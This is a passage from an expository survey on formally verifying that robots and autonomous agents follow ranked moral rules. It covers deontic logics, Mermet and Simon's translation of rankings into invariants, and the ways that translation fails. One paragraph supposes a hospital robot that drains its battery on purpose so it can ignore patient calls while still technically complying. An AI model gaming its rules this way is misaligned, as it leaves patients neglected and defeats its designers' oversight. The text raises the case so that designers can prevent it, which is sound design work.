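Van Fraassen's approach needs no ranking or weights. A set of rules is consistent in a given situation if some available option satisfies all of them. A consistent set is maximal if adding any other rule from the list would make it inconsistent. The ward robot has two maximal consistent sets, {A} and {B, C}. {A} is maximal despite being smaller, because no option satisfies A together with B or C.

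There are two ways to get obligations from these sets. Under the first, O p holds if p follows from at least one maximal set together with the facts. The robot then ought to stay and ought to go, which is a moral conflict. Under the second, O p holds only if p follows from every maximal set. The robot then ought to stay or go, but it isn't obliged to do either one in particular, so the rule permits both.

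The choice of reading affects whether a robot complies. Under the second reading, a robot that always stays satisfies every obligation. Under the first, it leaves one obligation unmet, as does a robot that always goes. If complying means having no unmet obligations, no behaviour complies under the first reading, so a verifier cannot prove that any robot does.

The second reading still rules out some behaviour. If the robot could also wait in the corridor, waiting would be a violation because it would satisfy none of the three rules. This is better than letting the robot set aside whichever rules it likes, but the reading permits too much when one rule is far more important than another. For the robot that must kill a human or leave a door open, "do not kill" and "shut the door" each form a maximal set, so it may kill the human or leave the door open.

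Working from a list of written rules also stops Mary from combining "be at the airport or break a window" with her duty to be at the gym, because that weakened duty isn't on the list. According to van der Torre and Tan, van Fraassen allowed duties to combine only when they are consistent, but he had trouble formalising this and wondered whether he needed a language for talking about the imperatives themselves.

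### Prioritised defaults

Horty connected van Fraassen's proposal with default logic, which computer scientists use for rules that have exceptions. A default has the form "if p, then normally q". In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty uses this logic to explain how reasons support actions and how some reasons defeat others. Rules A, B and C each become a default, and an ordering records which has priority.

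The theory selects sets of defaults that an agent could accept together. Take any set of defaults and add their conclusions to the facts. Relative to that set:

- a default is triggered if its "if" part follows
- it is conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows
- it is defeated if some higher-ranked triggered default supports the opposite conclusion

The set is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. In the ward example, {A} is stable when A has the highest priority, since staying rules out satisfying B or C. {B, C} is not stable, because A is triggered and defeats both. The robot must therefore stay. Without the priorities, {B, C} is also stable, and the stable sets are the two maximal consistent sets.

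Horty then faces the same choice between "some" and "every". A review of *Reasons as Defaults* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* relates his two ways of deriving obligations to "credulous" and "skeptical" reasoning with defaults. In the credulous version, something is obligatory if at least one acceptable set of conclusions supports it, so obligations can conflict.

Prioritised defaults agree with strict priority about x and y, but the two can disagree when following one rule triggers another. Suppose a robot has these rules, from highest to lowest:

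1. If you have been in the isolation room today, do not serve food.
2. Serve lunch at noon.
3. Clean the isolation room in the morning.

Strict priority compares complete plans. Skipping the cleaning and serving lunch breaks only the lowest rule, so the robot must do that. Under prioritised defaults, the robot must clean the isolation room because no other default supports leaving it uncleaned. Cleaning triggers rule 1, which defeats rule 2, so the robot does not serve lunch. Most hospitals would presumably prefer a late cleaning to a missed lunch. The two methods give opposite results from the same rules and ranking, so a designer who gives a verifier only a ranked list has not fully stated a composite rule.

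### Logics that tolerate conflicts without settling them

Standard deontic logic excludes conflicts between obligations that look commonplace. In *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, Goble (2009) asks what principles should govern reasoning about obligations if such conflicts are possible. Some of his systems restrict agglomeration. In *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte describe one of these systems, which disallows agglomeration for all prima facie obligations, and use it to build a logic in which the restriction depends on the context. In a system without agglomeration, O A, O B and O C can all be true of the ward robot without implying that it ought to satisfy all three rules together.

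Other systems by Goble restrict inheritance: when q follows logically from p, O p implies O q only if p is permissible. If O p and O ¬p both hold, then p is forbidden, so O p no longer implies O(p or r). The argument that everything is obligatory therefore fails at its first step.

These restrictions allow a consistent description of the robot's situation, but they do not determine whether it should stay or go. Goble (2004), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II*, gets closer by using several normative standards, each with its own ordering of possible worlds from better to worse. In one sense of "ought", the robot ought to do whatever at least one standard requires; in another, it ought to do only what every standard requires. If a safety standard requires staying and a service standard requires going, the robot ought to do each in the first sense, but in the second it ought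 only to do one or the other. Goble's models also allow the standards to be ranked, and if safety ranked above service, the robot ought to stay.

*Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* leaves the ranking of outcomes outside the logic. An obligation O p follows from a set of goals when p is true in all the best models of those goals, where a model is a way that things could turn out. Designers can use strict priority, counting or weights to decide which outcomes are best, and the logic then derives the robot's obligation from that ranking.

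The table compares verdicts on a robot that always stays.

| Composite rule | What the robot must do | Does "always x" comply? |
|---|---|---|
| strict priority, A first | stay | yes |
| fewest rules broken | go | no |
| weights 3, 1, 1 | stay | yes |
| weights 2, 1, 1 | either | yes |
| every maximal set, no ranking | either | yes |
| some maximal set, no ranking | both, which is impossible | no, and nothing else does |
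| prioritised defaults, A highest | stay | yes |

The proof about the robot's behaviour is the same in every row, so saying that the robot "has been proved ethical" means little without stating the composite rule.

### Ties and rules that nobody can rank

With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the robot may either stay or go because the two options are equally good. With unranked maximal sets, it may also do either, but because the rules have no ranking at all. The methods give different results if we add a minor rule D, on saving battery power, that favours staying. With weights, any positive weight for D breaks the tie, so the robot must stay. With maximal sets, the sets become {A, D} and {B, C}, so the robot may still go.

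If Nagel is right that people cannot always compare values from different sources, the second treatment represents some conflicts more accurately, and a designer who assigns weights invents a comparison. Bonnet and colleagues avoid unranked rules by assuming a total order. This simplifies the proof, but someone must then decide which rule takes priority in every pair, and a list of 20 moral rules contains 190 pairs.

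The ranking can also be partial. If the hospital ranks A above B but cannot decide between A and C, prioritised defaults give two stable sets, {A} and {C}, so the robot may stay or go. C is enough to justify going, even though A defeats B.

An agent that may choose either option can still go wrong by switching between them. The ward robot might keep setting off towards the caller and turning back halfway. If the composite rule applies to each choice separately, it permits all of these choices, even though the robot leaves the unsteady patient alone and never reaches the caller. Applying the rule to whole runs solves this, because a run that satisfies none of the three rules is worse than one that satisfies A. The verifier then has to prove properties of complete runs, which is harder than checking choices one at a time.

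### Orders that change with context

Ross holds that keeping promises normally comes before benevolence, but that benevolence comes first when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. No fixed order of the two duties captures this. A designer could split them into narrower duties, for example by ranking the prevention of serious accidents above trivial promises and important promises above small favours. Or the order could depend on the situation, as in Bonnet and colleagues' rule that respect takes priority over caution on the way to the emergency room.

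Dennis formalises such changes with a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. When the condition φ holds, the function f turns the agent's current ethical encoding (its rules or weights) into a new one. In one of her examples, a smart home assigns −1 to having the lights on and either 0 or 2 to people being able to see, depending on the context. In the dark, switching the lights on therefore scores −1 in one context and +1 in the other. Horty instead extends his default theory to let an agent reason about the priority of its reasons, so that "in an emergency, C outranks A" can itself be a default.

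A context-dependent order is still a single composite rule, and a verifier can treat the context as part of the state. If C outranks A whenever the caller has chest pain, "always x" complies on ordinary calls but not on those. The proof must also cover how the agent recognises the context, because a robot that mistakes chest pain for a request for water will use the wrong order, even if it follows that order correctly.

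An agent may also exploit the composite rule if it can bring about the context on which the rule depends. Suppose the hospital lets the robot ignore calls whenever it reports that its battery is low. A robot that ran its battery down every afternoon could satisfy the composite rule while neglecting most of the patients. To prevent this, the designers need either a condition that the robot cannot influence or another rule about how the robot may influence the condition.

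### The duty left unmet

Some philosophers object that a ranking hides what the agent failed to do. Under strict priority, a robot that stays with the unsteady patient complies fully, even though someone else went without medicine. Philosophers call what is left of the overridden duty a moral remainder. Ross thinks a prima facie duty still exists after another duty overrides it. In his view, a person who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve someone's distress should feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and must somehow make it up to the person they promised.

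Designers can state the residual duty as a separate rule, for example "if you leave a call unanswered, alert a nurse within one minute". Suppose two robots always choose x, but only one of them then alerts a nurse. Both satisfy strict priority, but only the robot that alerts a nurse satisfies the additional rule, and a verifier can prove this. Duties that arise only after a violation cause difficulties in deontic logic, but ranking the original rules does not prevent designers from adding them.

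Ross says the duty of reparation rests on a previous wrongful act, so it would not apply in his promise example, where the person acted rightly. A rule that told the robot to make amends whenever it violated the composite rule would likewise never apply to a robot that stayed, because staying complies with the composite rule. The rule must instead apply whenever the robot violates C itself, so the robot must keep a record of each moral rule it breaks, including those it was right to break.

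The additional rule also needs a place in the ranking, because it can conflict with A. If the only alarm button is in the corridor, for example, the robot can't alert a nurse without leaving the unsteady patient alone. The rule also can't make up for every loss. A nurse can bring a painkiller an hour late, but if the caller needed an injection within minutes to survive, a late alert doesn't help. Williams and Conee would still disagree about whether the robot had wronged the caller.

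## Proof by translating ranked moral rules into invariants

A theorem prover shows that a property always holds, but an agent under a composite ethical rule must follow some of its moral rules only some of the time. For example, a car that puts caution first should drive at least 80 km/h on a dry highway and at most 30 km/h on an icy one. The car breaks the respect rule, which sets the 80 km/h minimum, when the highway is icy. An attempt to prove that the rule always holds would therefore fail, even though the car does what its makers want. Bonnet and colleagues name this mismatch as the main obstacle their work tries to remove.

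They build the ranking into the moral rules before the proof starts, a solution Mermet and Simon published in a simpler form in 2016. For the car, "on a highway, at least 80" becomes "on a highway without ice, at least 80". A car that puts caution first can satisfy the new rule in every state, so a prover can treat the rule as an ordinary invariant.

### Agents as trees of goals

The method uses GDT4MAS, a modelling language and proof system that Mermet and Simon had developed for multi-agent systems, in which several agents act in the same environment. The designer describes the environment with a list of variables and an invariant. Each type of agent has its own variables and invariant, and a goal decomposition tree (GDT) that defines its behaviour.

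The agent's main goal is at the root of the tree. Every goal has a plan, which is either a single action or one or more subgoals under an operator. One operator makes the agent carry out two subgoals in order. Another makes it try a second subgoal only if the first fails, and a third repeats a subgoal until the agent reaches the goal above it. Mermet and Simon's standard example is an agent that has to light a room. It first tries walking in, because a photoelectric cell should detect it and turn on the lamp. The cell sometimes fails, so the agent may have to use the switch.

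Each goal has a satisfaction condition, a formula that is true once the plan has succeeded. A goal whose plan can fail also has a property that is guaranteed to hold after failure. Bonnet and colleagues give the example of opening a door. If the plan succeeds, the door is open and the agent is standing in front of it. If the plan fails, perhaps because the door is locked, the door is still closed and the agent has not moved, so a backup plan can rely on the agent's position.

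Software turns the tree into proof obligations, which are formulas in first-order logic. If all of them are true, the modelled agent is correct. *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008) gives the templates. Some obligations state that achieving the subgoals achieves the goal above them. For a repeated subgoal, the designer names a quantity, such as the distance to a target, and the obligation is that this quantity shrinks on every round, so the repetition must end. The obligations that matter for moral rules state that each action at the bottom of the tree preserves the invariants, whether the action succeeds or fails.

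The reasoning is the same as for the speed limit, but it also covers actions that fail. Suppose a robot must stay on a grid, and its action "move right" has the precondition that the robot is not in the last column. If the action succeeds, the robot is still on the grid. If it fails because another object occupies the next cell, the robot stays where it is. Only the agent's actions can change its variables, so the invariant cannot break between actions.

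The prover handles the obligations one at a time. Each depends only on one goal and its immediate subgoals, so a designer who changes one branch of the tree doesn't have to verify the rest again. In *A new proof system to verify GDT agents*, Mermet and Simon claim that an automatic prover such as PVS can prove the obligations "in most cases", and they revise the templates so that it can prove more of them.

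In a later example, from *Using Proof Failures to Help Debugging MAS* (Mermet and Simon, 2019), one agent turns wheat into flour and another turns flour into bread. The flour sits on a shelf that holds two pounds. The software generated 18 proof obligations, and PVS proved all but two. One was that making a pound of flour leaves exactly one more pound on the shelf. The other was that putting flour on the shelf preserves the invariants, which include the two-pound limit. Mermet and Simon traced the first failure to a real fault in the design. The agent uses up the wheat before it puts the flour on the shelf, and another agent can change the stock between those two steps. GDT4MAS has an operator that locks chosen variables while an agent carries out a plan, and a designer could use it to prevent this kind of interference.

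### Writing down the rules and the ranking

In this method, a moral rule is a list of contexts, each with the values that the rule allows certain variables to take. The caution rule has one context, ice, in which it allows speeds from 0 to 30:

{(weather = ice, {(speed, {0…30})})}

A rule can have several contexts. A fuller caution rule might allow at most 30 km/h on ice and at most 50 in fog.

Mermet and Simon define an ethical rule as a partial function from conditions to orderings of the moral rules. They cannot write it in the same form as a moral rule because it does not describe good or bad states. If *er* is the ethical rule and *p* is a condition that the agent can perceive, then *er*(*p*)(1) is the moral rule with the highest priority when *p* holds, *er*(*p*)(2) is the next, and so on. Each ordering ranks every moral rule once, with no ties. The function is partial because the designer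 may leave some conditions without an ordering.

"Caution always comes before respect" needs only one condition, which is always true:

{(true, {(1, caution), (2, respect)})}

The rule that reverses the order on the way to the emergency room needs two:

{(no emergency, {(1, caution), (2, respect)}), (emergency, {(1, respect), (2, caution)})}

In the 2017 version, Bonnet and colleagues attach each moral rule to a moral value, such as caution or honesty. The ethical rule ranks the values, and this determines the ranking of the moral rules. If 20 moral rules rest on four values, for example, the designer compares six pairs of values instead of 190 pairs of rules. The method assumes that two rules resting on the same value never contradict each other. Bonnet and colleagues think such contradictions are unlikely but write that someone still has to check for them.

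### From the ranking to an invariant

When one moral rule ranks above another under some condition, the translation generates three kinds of formula, which can be called priority, fallback and overlap formulas. Let *h* be the context of the higher rule and *H* the set of values it allows for a variable *V*. Let *l* be the context of the lower rule and *L* the set of values it allows for *V*. The symbol ∩ stands for the values two sets have in common, and ∅ for the empty set.

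| Kind | Formula | For the car, with caution first |
|---|---|---|
| priority | *h* → *V* ∈ *H* | on ice, at most 30 |
| fallback | ¬*h* → (*l* → *V* ∈ *L*) | without ice, at least 80 on a highway |
| overlap | (*h* and *l*) → (*H* ∩ *L* ≠ ∅ → *V* ∈ *H* ∩ *L*) | on an icy highway, a speed that both rules allow, if there is one |

The priority formula makes the agent follow the higher rule wherever that rule applies, and the fallback formula makes it follow the lower rule everywhere else. For the car, the overlap formula has no effect because no speed is both at most 30 and at least 80, so the invariant consists of only the priority and fallback formulas.

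The overlap formula requires the agent to obey both rules when it can. Suppose the respect rule's minimum speed on highways were only 20 km/h. On an icy highway, speeds from 20 to 30 km/h would then satisfy both rules. A car going 10 km/h would satisfy the priority formula, and the fallback formula would not apply because there is ice. Only the overlap formula rules this speed out. With one variable and one context per rule, the three formulas together amount to strict priority, applied separately to each state.

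The number of formulas grows with the number of contexts. In the general case that Mermet and Simon write out, one rule has two contexts and the other has three. When the rule with two contexts ranks higher, there are two priority formulas, three fallback formulas and six overlap formulas, one for each pairing of a context from one rule with a context from the other. A second condition that reverses the ranking adds another 11, for a total of 22. The translation repeats this for each variable that the rules mention, and a rule that does not mention a variable counts as allowing it any value.

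Both papers give the formulas only for the case of two moral rules. Bonnet and colleagues expect the procedure to work for any number of rules and think a program could carry it out. The general formulas would become very long, but the researchers expect them to shrink a great deal once a designer fills in particular rules, as happens in their examples.

### Two traffic lights

In Mermet and Simon's first worked example, an agent sets the traffic light on road 1 where it crosses road 2. To prevent accidents, one moral rule forbids a green light on road 1 while the light on road 2 is green or orange. The other requires the light on road 1 to always be green because road 1 is considered so important. The rules conflict whenever the light on road 2 is green or orange. The ethical rule ranks the safety rule first under all conditions.

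Safety is the higher rule, and its context is that light 2 is green or orange. The context of the lower rule is always true. The translation gives:

- priority: light 2 ∈ {green, orange} → light 1 ∈ {orange, red}
- fallback: light 2 ∉ {green, orange} → light 1 ∈ {green}
- overlap: light 2 ∈ {green, orange} → ({orange, red} ∩ {green} ≠ ∅ → light 1 ∈ {orange, red} ∩ {green})

The sets {orange, red} and {green} have no colour in common, so the overlap formula is true whatever the agent does, and Mermet and Simon drop it. The other two formulas make up the invariant, which requires light 1 to be orange or red while light 2 is green or orange, and green while light 2 is red.

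An agent that maintains this invariant breaks the rule about road 1 whenever road 2 has green, but still complies with the ethical rule. If an agent kept light 1 red all day, it would never break the safety rule, but it would break the invariant as soon as light 2 turned red.

The result depends on the ranking. If the ethical rule ranked the importance of road 1 first, the same translation would produce the invariant "light 1 is green". A prover would then accept an agent that always kept light 1 green, even while both roads had green.

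### A reason for missing a meeting

Mermet and Simon chose their second example because it raises a more familiar ethical question and because they had not designed it to suit their method. Agent A proposes a meeting date to agents B and C. C cannot come and must give each of the others a reason. There are four possible reasons:

- r1: C has a date with A's wife
- r2: C is ill
- r3: A is bad at organising meetings
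- r4: C had an accident with the car that B lent it

Reasons r1 and r3 would hurt A, and r4 would hurt B. One moral rule forbids C from hurting anyone, so C must answer A with r2 or r4. The other forbids C from lying, so C must give the true reason. Both rules apply at all times, and the ethical rule ranks not hurting anyone above honesty.

The priority formula requires C to answer A with r2 or r4. The fallback formula has no effect, because the rule against hurting people always applies. The overlap formula compares {r2, r4} with the set containing only the true reason. If the true reason is r2 or r4, it is in both sets, and C must give it. If the true reason is r1 or r3, the sets do not overlap, and C may give either harmless answer.

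The formulas for B have the same form, except that the harmless answers are r1, r2 and r3. Mermet and Simon give A's results. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) works through a variant that includes the answers to B. It is a report from ETHICAA, the research project behind both papers.

| True reason | C's answer to A | C's answer to B |
|---|---|---|
| r1 (A's wife) | r2 or r4 | r1 |
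| r2 (ill) | r2 | r2 |
| r3 (A organises badly) | r2 or r4 | r3 |
| r4 (B's car) | r4 | r1, r2 or r3 |

C may therefore give A and B different reasons for missing the same meeting, lying only to the person whom the truth would hurt. An agent that always claimed to be ill would never hurt anyone but would not comply. For example, if C has crashed B's car, the truth does not hurt A, so C must tell A about the accident.

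### The trolley problem

Boissier and colleagues also apply the translation to a runaway trolley. The agent can switch the trolley to another track or do nothing. A utilitarian rule requires it to switch when more people are on the current track than on the other. A deontological rule, meant to stop the agent from deliberately causing deaths, requires it to do nothing when anyone is on the other track. The rules conflict when five people are on the current track and one is on the other.

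The utilitarian rule comes first in the report's ethical rule, so the agent must switch. If each track has the same number of people, the utilitarian rule does not apply, and the fallback formula requires the agent to do nothing. Under this ranking, the agent can choose freely only when both tracks are empty. If the deontological rule came first, the agent would have to let the five die.

### What remains to be proved about the agent

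The translation produces an invariant but does not prove that any agent maintains it. Mermet and Simon start from an agent already verified against its specification and add the new formulas to its invariant. In the 2008 templates, most proof obligations use the agent's invariant only as a premise, so their earlier proofs remain valid when formulas are added to it. The verifier only has to prove that the starting values satisfy the new formulas and that every action preserves them.

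Suppose that C answers A in one of two ways. If the true reason is r2 or r4, C gives it. Otherwise, C claims to be ill. Suppose also that the true reason and the answer are both C's own variables, and that the answer's starting value satisfies the invariant. Each branch of C's tree ends in an action, and each action gives rise to an obligation:

- In the truthful branch, the true reason is r2 or r4 and the answer becomes equal to it. The answer is harmless and true, so both the priority formula and the overlap formula hold.
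- In the other branch, the true reason is r1 or r3 and the answer becomes r2. The answer is harmless, so the priority formula holds. No harmless answer is true, so the overlap formula requires nothing.

If sending an answer can fail, the property guaranteed on failure must be that nothing has changed, so that the invariant still holds. This completes the proof for A. The same obligation cannot be proved for the agent that always claims to be ill, because the answer r2 violates the overlap formula when the true reason is r4.

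The proof shows that the generated formulas hold in every state of every run of the modelled agent. This means B ⊆ E, where B is the agent's behaviour and E is the set of runs that satisfy those formulas throughout. The agent therefore complies with a composite rule under one particular ranking, but not with each moral rule, since C still lies to A about A's wife.

Mermet and Simon define compliance with a ranking only through the formulas they generate from it. If those formulas misrepresent the ranking, as they can when several contexts of one rule hold at once, the proof shows compliance with the wrong ranking.

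In their paper on debugging, Mermet and Simon attribute most failed proofs to design errors. But a proof can also fail for an agent that complies, because of how the 2008 method builds its obligations. Each obligation includes a description of the circumstances in which the agent pursues a goal, and the software usually has to use a weaker description than the exact one. The prover may then fail because it must consider situations the agent never encounters.

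### How far the model matches the agent

In many formal methods, a programmer translates the verified design into code by hand and can introduce mistakes. GDT4MAS avoids this step by using a formally verified procedure to translate goal trees into programs. Mermet and Simon (2015) describe the procedure, which has a working version for Java, in *Using GDT4MAS as a Formal Support for Engineering Multi-Agents*. They still recommend testing, because the proof does not cover the compiler or the computer that runs the program. Designers can formalise only the parts that matter most for safety, in which case the proof assumes that the other parts work correctly.

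The proof also depends on assumptions about the environment. Mermet and colleagues show how to model an agent with imperfect perception, such as one that sees colours only as black or white. The designer adds a variable for what the agent perceives and an environment invariant that links this variable to the real colour. A designer could model the car's ice sensor the same way, with an invariant that the sensor detects ice whenever there is ice. The verifier could then prove that the car keeps to 30 on real ice, but the proof would hold only while the sensor worked.

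Other agents are part of the environment too. The 2008 templates state an agent's invariant in terms of the agent's own variables, which no other agent can change. This works for C's answers, but the traffic-light invariant also mentions light 2. If both lights are environment variables, the formula belongs in the environment's invariant, and the verifier must show that every agent at the crossroads preserves it, including whichever controls light 2.

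The papers from 2016 and 2017 derive invariants for the traffic-light agent and for C, but they give no goal tree for either and report no prover runs on them. They show how to state a ranking as a property that can be proved, and the wheat and flour examples show that the prover can handle small systems of the same kind. No one in this line of work has yet reported a complete proof that a particular agent follows an ethical rule. Deductive proof is still at an early stage for multi-agent systems in general. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) demonstrates the approach with Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs, on components it describes as simple so far. It leaves verifying agents' reasoning loops and comparing proof assistants with model checkers in detail to future work.

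## Where the translation into invariants fails

Mermet and Simon admit that they give formulas for only two moral rules and that their notation restricts each variable separately. They also write that the translation turns conflicting moral rules into consistent formulas. This is true of their examples, but a few small cases show that it is not true in general.

### Conditions with gaps and overlaps

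Every generated formula begins with one of the ethical rule's conditions. If none of these conditions holds, all the formulas are true whatever the agent does. Suppose a car records whether it is on an emergency trip as "yes", "no" or "unknown". Its ethical rule ranks respect first when the value is "yes" and caution first when it is "no". While the value is "unknown", the car can drive at 100 km/h on an icy country road and still comply, because the invariant contains the caution rule only in formulas that begin with "yes" or "no". This happens although the moral rules don't conflict on that road, since the respect rule applies only to highways.

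If two conditions that hold at once give opposite rankings, the formulas can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose respect comes first when a patient is on board and caution comes first at night. On an icy highway at night with a patient on board, one priority formula requires a speed of at least 80 km/h and another requires at most 30 km/h. On an icy country road, the formulas are compatible because both rankings lead to a limit of 30 km/h.

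Exactly one condition should be true in every case. A verifier can prove this before examining the agent, by showing that at least one condition is always true and no two are ever true together. Designers can guarantee it by writing the conditions as a chain: "patient on board", then "no patient on board, and night", then "otherwise". To write the chain, they have to decide what happens at night with a patient on board, which the original rule left open.

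Mermet and colleagues already impose part of this requirement on goal trees. When an agent uses two conditions to choose between subgoals, at least one condition must always be true. Both can be true, in which case the agent picks one of the subgoals. An invariant doesn't allow such a choice, because all its formulas must be true together.

### Rules with several contexts

Even under a single ranking that always applies, the formulas can contradict each other when several contexts of one moral rule hold at once. Suppose a hospital robot must take one of three corridors. The higher-ranked rule is about safety and has two contexts:

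- if the floor of corridor 3 is wet, take corridor 1 or 2
- if a bed is blocking corridor 1, take corridor 2 or 3

The lower-ranked rule tells the robot to take corridor 1 or 3 at all times, because patients sleep beside corridor 2. When the floor is wet and the bed is in the way, only corridor 2 is safe, so a robot that puts safety first should take it. The translation instead produces these demands:

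| Formulas | Calculation | Corridor required |
|---|---|---|
| both priority formulas together | {1, 2} ∩ {2, 3} | 2 |
| overlap formula for the wet floor | {1, 2} ∩ {1, 3} | 1 |
| overlap formula for the bed | {2, 3} ∩ {1, 3} | 3 |

The overlap formulas cause the problem because each compares the lower rule with only one context of the safety rule. The formula for the wet floor sends the robot down corridor 1, where the bed is.

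The same thing can happen to the car. Suppose the caution rule allows at most 30 km/h on ice and at most 50 km/h in fog, and the respect rule requires at least 40 km/h on a highway. On a highway with both ice and fog, a car driving at 30 km/h obeys the caution rule. But speeds from 40 to 50 km/h satisfy both the fog limit and the respect rule, so an overlap formula requires a speed in that range. The ice limit forbids all of those speeds.

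Combining all the contexts of a rule that currently hold, before comparing it with another rule, fixes this problem. The safety rule then allows only corridor 2, which the lower rule does not allow, so the overlap formula has no effect and the robot takes corridor 2. Designers can also keep the original formulas and write contexts that never hold at the same time. For the safety rule, these would be "only the wet floor", "only the bed" and "both".

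### Three or more rules

Bonnet and colleagues expect the translation to extend beyond two rules. An obvious way to do this is to generate an overlap formula for every pair of rules. This fails when any two of the rules are compatible but all of them together are not. Suppose a robot assigns a patient to room a, b or c under three rules, listed from highest to lowest priority:

1. To control infection, use a or b.
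2. To prevent falls, use b or c.
3. To protect privacy, use a or c.

Only room b satisfies both infection control and fall prevention, only room a satisfies both infection control and privacy, and only room c satisfies both fall prevention and privacy. If each pair of rules had its own formula, the robot would have to put the patient in all three rooms at once.

Adding the rules one at a time, in order of priority, avoids the contradiction. The procedure starts with all the rooms and, for each rule, keeps only the remaining rooms that the rule allows. If a rule allows none of them, the procedure skips that rule.

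| Rule added | Rooms it allows | Rooms left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | a, b, c |
| infection control | a, b | a, b |
| fall prevention | b, c | b |
| privacy | a, c | b (rule skipped) |

The patient goes to room b. If privacy ranked above fall prevention, the same procedure would give room a.

To state this in general, let *D* be the set of all values that a variable *V* can take. Let *S*ᵢ be the set of values that rule *i* allows in the current situation, taking into account all its contexts that hold. If the rule does not apply, *S*ᵢ is *D*. Then:

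- *R*₀ = *D*
- *R*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *S*ᵢ if this set is not empty, and otherwise *R*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ₋₁

With *n* rules, the invariant is *V* ∈ *R*ₙ. No step can empty the set, so some value always satisfies the invariant. For two rules with one context each, this gives the same result as the original formulas.

### Contradictions that pass the prover

If an agent's invariant contradicts itself, the prover accepts every action. The proof obligation for an action assumes that the invariant holds before the action and requires that it still hold afterwards, and anything follows from a contradictory assumption. In the templates of Mermet and colleagues, the check on the agent's starting values would still fail, because no values satisfy a contradiction.

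There is no such check for the environment. Mermet and colleagues define an environment by its variables, its invariant and a set of properties that stay true once they become true, but give it no starting values. If the room assignment is an environment variable and a designer adds the three pairwise formulas to the environment's invariant, the prover will accept any agent, including one that does not meet its own specification.

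A contradiction that arises only in some situations is harder to notice. The corridor formulas contradict each other only when the floor is wet and the bed is in the way. If they are part of the environment's invariant, the proof assumes that these two conditions never occur together, so it doesn't cover what the robot does when they do.

A verifier can catch both kinds of contradiction with an extra proof that, for every combination of values outside the agent's control, the agent has at least one option that satisfies all the formulas. The corridor formulas fail this test. Formulas built by adding rules in order of priority always pass it for a single variable.

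### Variables that depend on each other

Mermet and Simon give an example of a moral rule that does not fit their notation. To avoid skidding on ice, a car must drive more slowly the more sharply it turns:

weather = ice → speed + angle/2 ≤ 40

The notation specifies the allowed speeds and the allowed angles separately, so the car may combine any allowed speed with any allowed angle. A speed limit of 30 km/h and an angle limit of 20 would be safe, because 30 + 20/2 = 40. But these limits forbid driving straight ahead at 40 km/h and turning at an angle of 60 at 10 km/h, both of which the rule allows. Limits of 40 km/h and 60 would permit both, but they would also permit turning at an angle of 60 at 40 km/h, where the sum is 70.

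A designer could make the set of allowed speeds depend on the angle, as {0 … 40 − angle/2}. The meeting example already has such a set, since the only honest answer depends on the true reason. The caution rule would then be correct on its own, but combining it with other rules could still give the wrong result. Suppose a lower-ranked respect rule requires at least 20 km/h. At an angle of 60, the caution rule allows at most 10, so no speed satisfies both rules. The car then complies by driving at 10, even if it could have taken a gentler turn and obeyed both. To prevent this, the translation must treat speed and angle as one variable whose values are pairs, and look for a pair that satisfies both rules.

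The formulas in the meeting example have a related problem. C must not hurt anyone, but they check only whether each answer would hurt the person who receives it. If C has a date with A's wife, C must lie to A and tell B the truth. Boissier and colleagues present this as correct because the answer to B satisfies both moral rules. But B could easily repeat it to A, which would hurt A. If C has instead crashed B's car, the formulas even allow C to lie to B by giving a date with A's wife as the reason.

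In this case, the designer can solve the problem within the notation by forbidding C from giving either colleague a reason that would hurt A or B. Illness is the only reason that hurts neither, so C must claim to be ill every time, which the original formulas forbid.

### Changes the agent does not make

An invariant that depends on the environment can become false without the agent doing anything. In the traffic-light example, suppose light 1 is green and light 2 is red. If another agent turns light 2 green, both roads have a green light, and the invariant of the agent that controls light 1 is false even though that agent has not acted.

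Cooperation between the two agents would not be enough to prevent this. Mermet and colleagues assume that agents act one at a time, in any order, and that nothing interrupts an action. If each agent can change only its own light, the lights can never leave the state in which light 1 is green and light 2 is red:

- If light 1 changes, it is no longer green while light 2 is red, which breaks the fallback formula.
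- If light 2 changes, light 1 is green while light 2 is green or orange, which breaks the priority formula.

For the same reasons, the lights can never enter this state from another one. Road 1 therefore either always has a green light or never has one.

One solution is to change both lights in a single action. Another is to mark changeovers with a variable and suspend the fallback formula during them, so that both lights can briefly be red. The priority formula would still apply, so the two roads would never both have green. But the agents could comply by starting a changeover and never finishing it. The verifier would therefore also have to prove that every changeover ends, which an invariant cannot express because it describes one state at a time.

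Mermet and Simon produced a failure of this kind by running the system in their flour example. With one pound of flour on the two-pound shelf, two producers each find room for another pound and use up some wheat. Each then adds a pound of flour, so the shelf holds three. Tests with a single producer would not reveal the fault, because it can't occur with only one. When the design locks the stock variable while a producer works, the prover succeeds on the whole system.

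Locks stop other agents from changing a variable, but the weather can still change it. Locks can also leave agents waiting for each other forever, and the proof method of Mermet and colleagues assumes that this does not happen.

A proof that an agent follows a moral rule in a shared environment therefore depends on everything else that can change that environment. The verifier can prove that other programs' actions preserve the invariant, but it has to assume this about the weather and pedestrians. For the car, it would have to assume that ice never forms while the car is going faster than 30 km/h, which is false. Without that assumption, the caution rule can be an invariant only if the car never exceeds 30 km/h anywhere ice might form.

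A more realistic caution rule would give the car time to react, for example by requiring it to brake whenever there is ice and its speed is above 30, and to keep braking until it reaches 30. This rule restricts what the car does next rather than which states it may be in, so a car doing 110 when ice forms has not yet broken it. A proof that the car obeys the rule would still have to assume that the sensor detects the ice, and a proof that the car slows to 30 would also have to assume that the brakes work on ice.

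## Model checking of agents that choose the least unethical plan

An uncrewed aircraft that is running out of fuel has to come down somewhere, even if every site within reach puts people or property at risk. No verifier can prove that such an aircraft keeps every moral rule. A verifier could instead try to prove the weaker claim that the aircraft never picks a worse site when it has a better one. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) set out to prove claims of this kind by model checking in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. Their earlier conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, gives the full rule for comparing plans.

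### When the agent reasons about ethics

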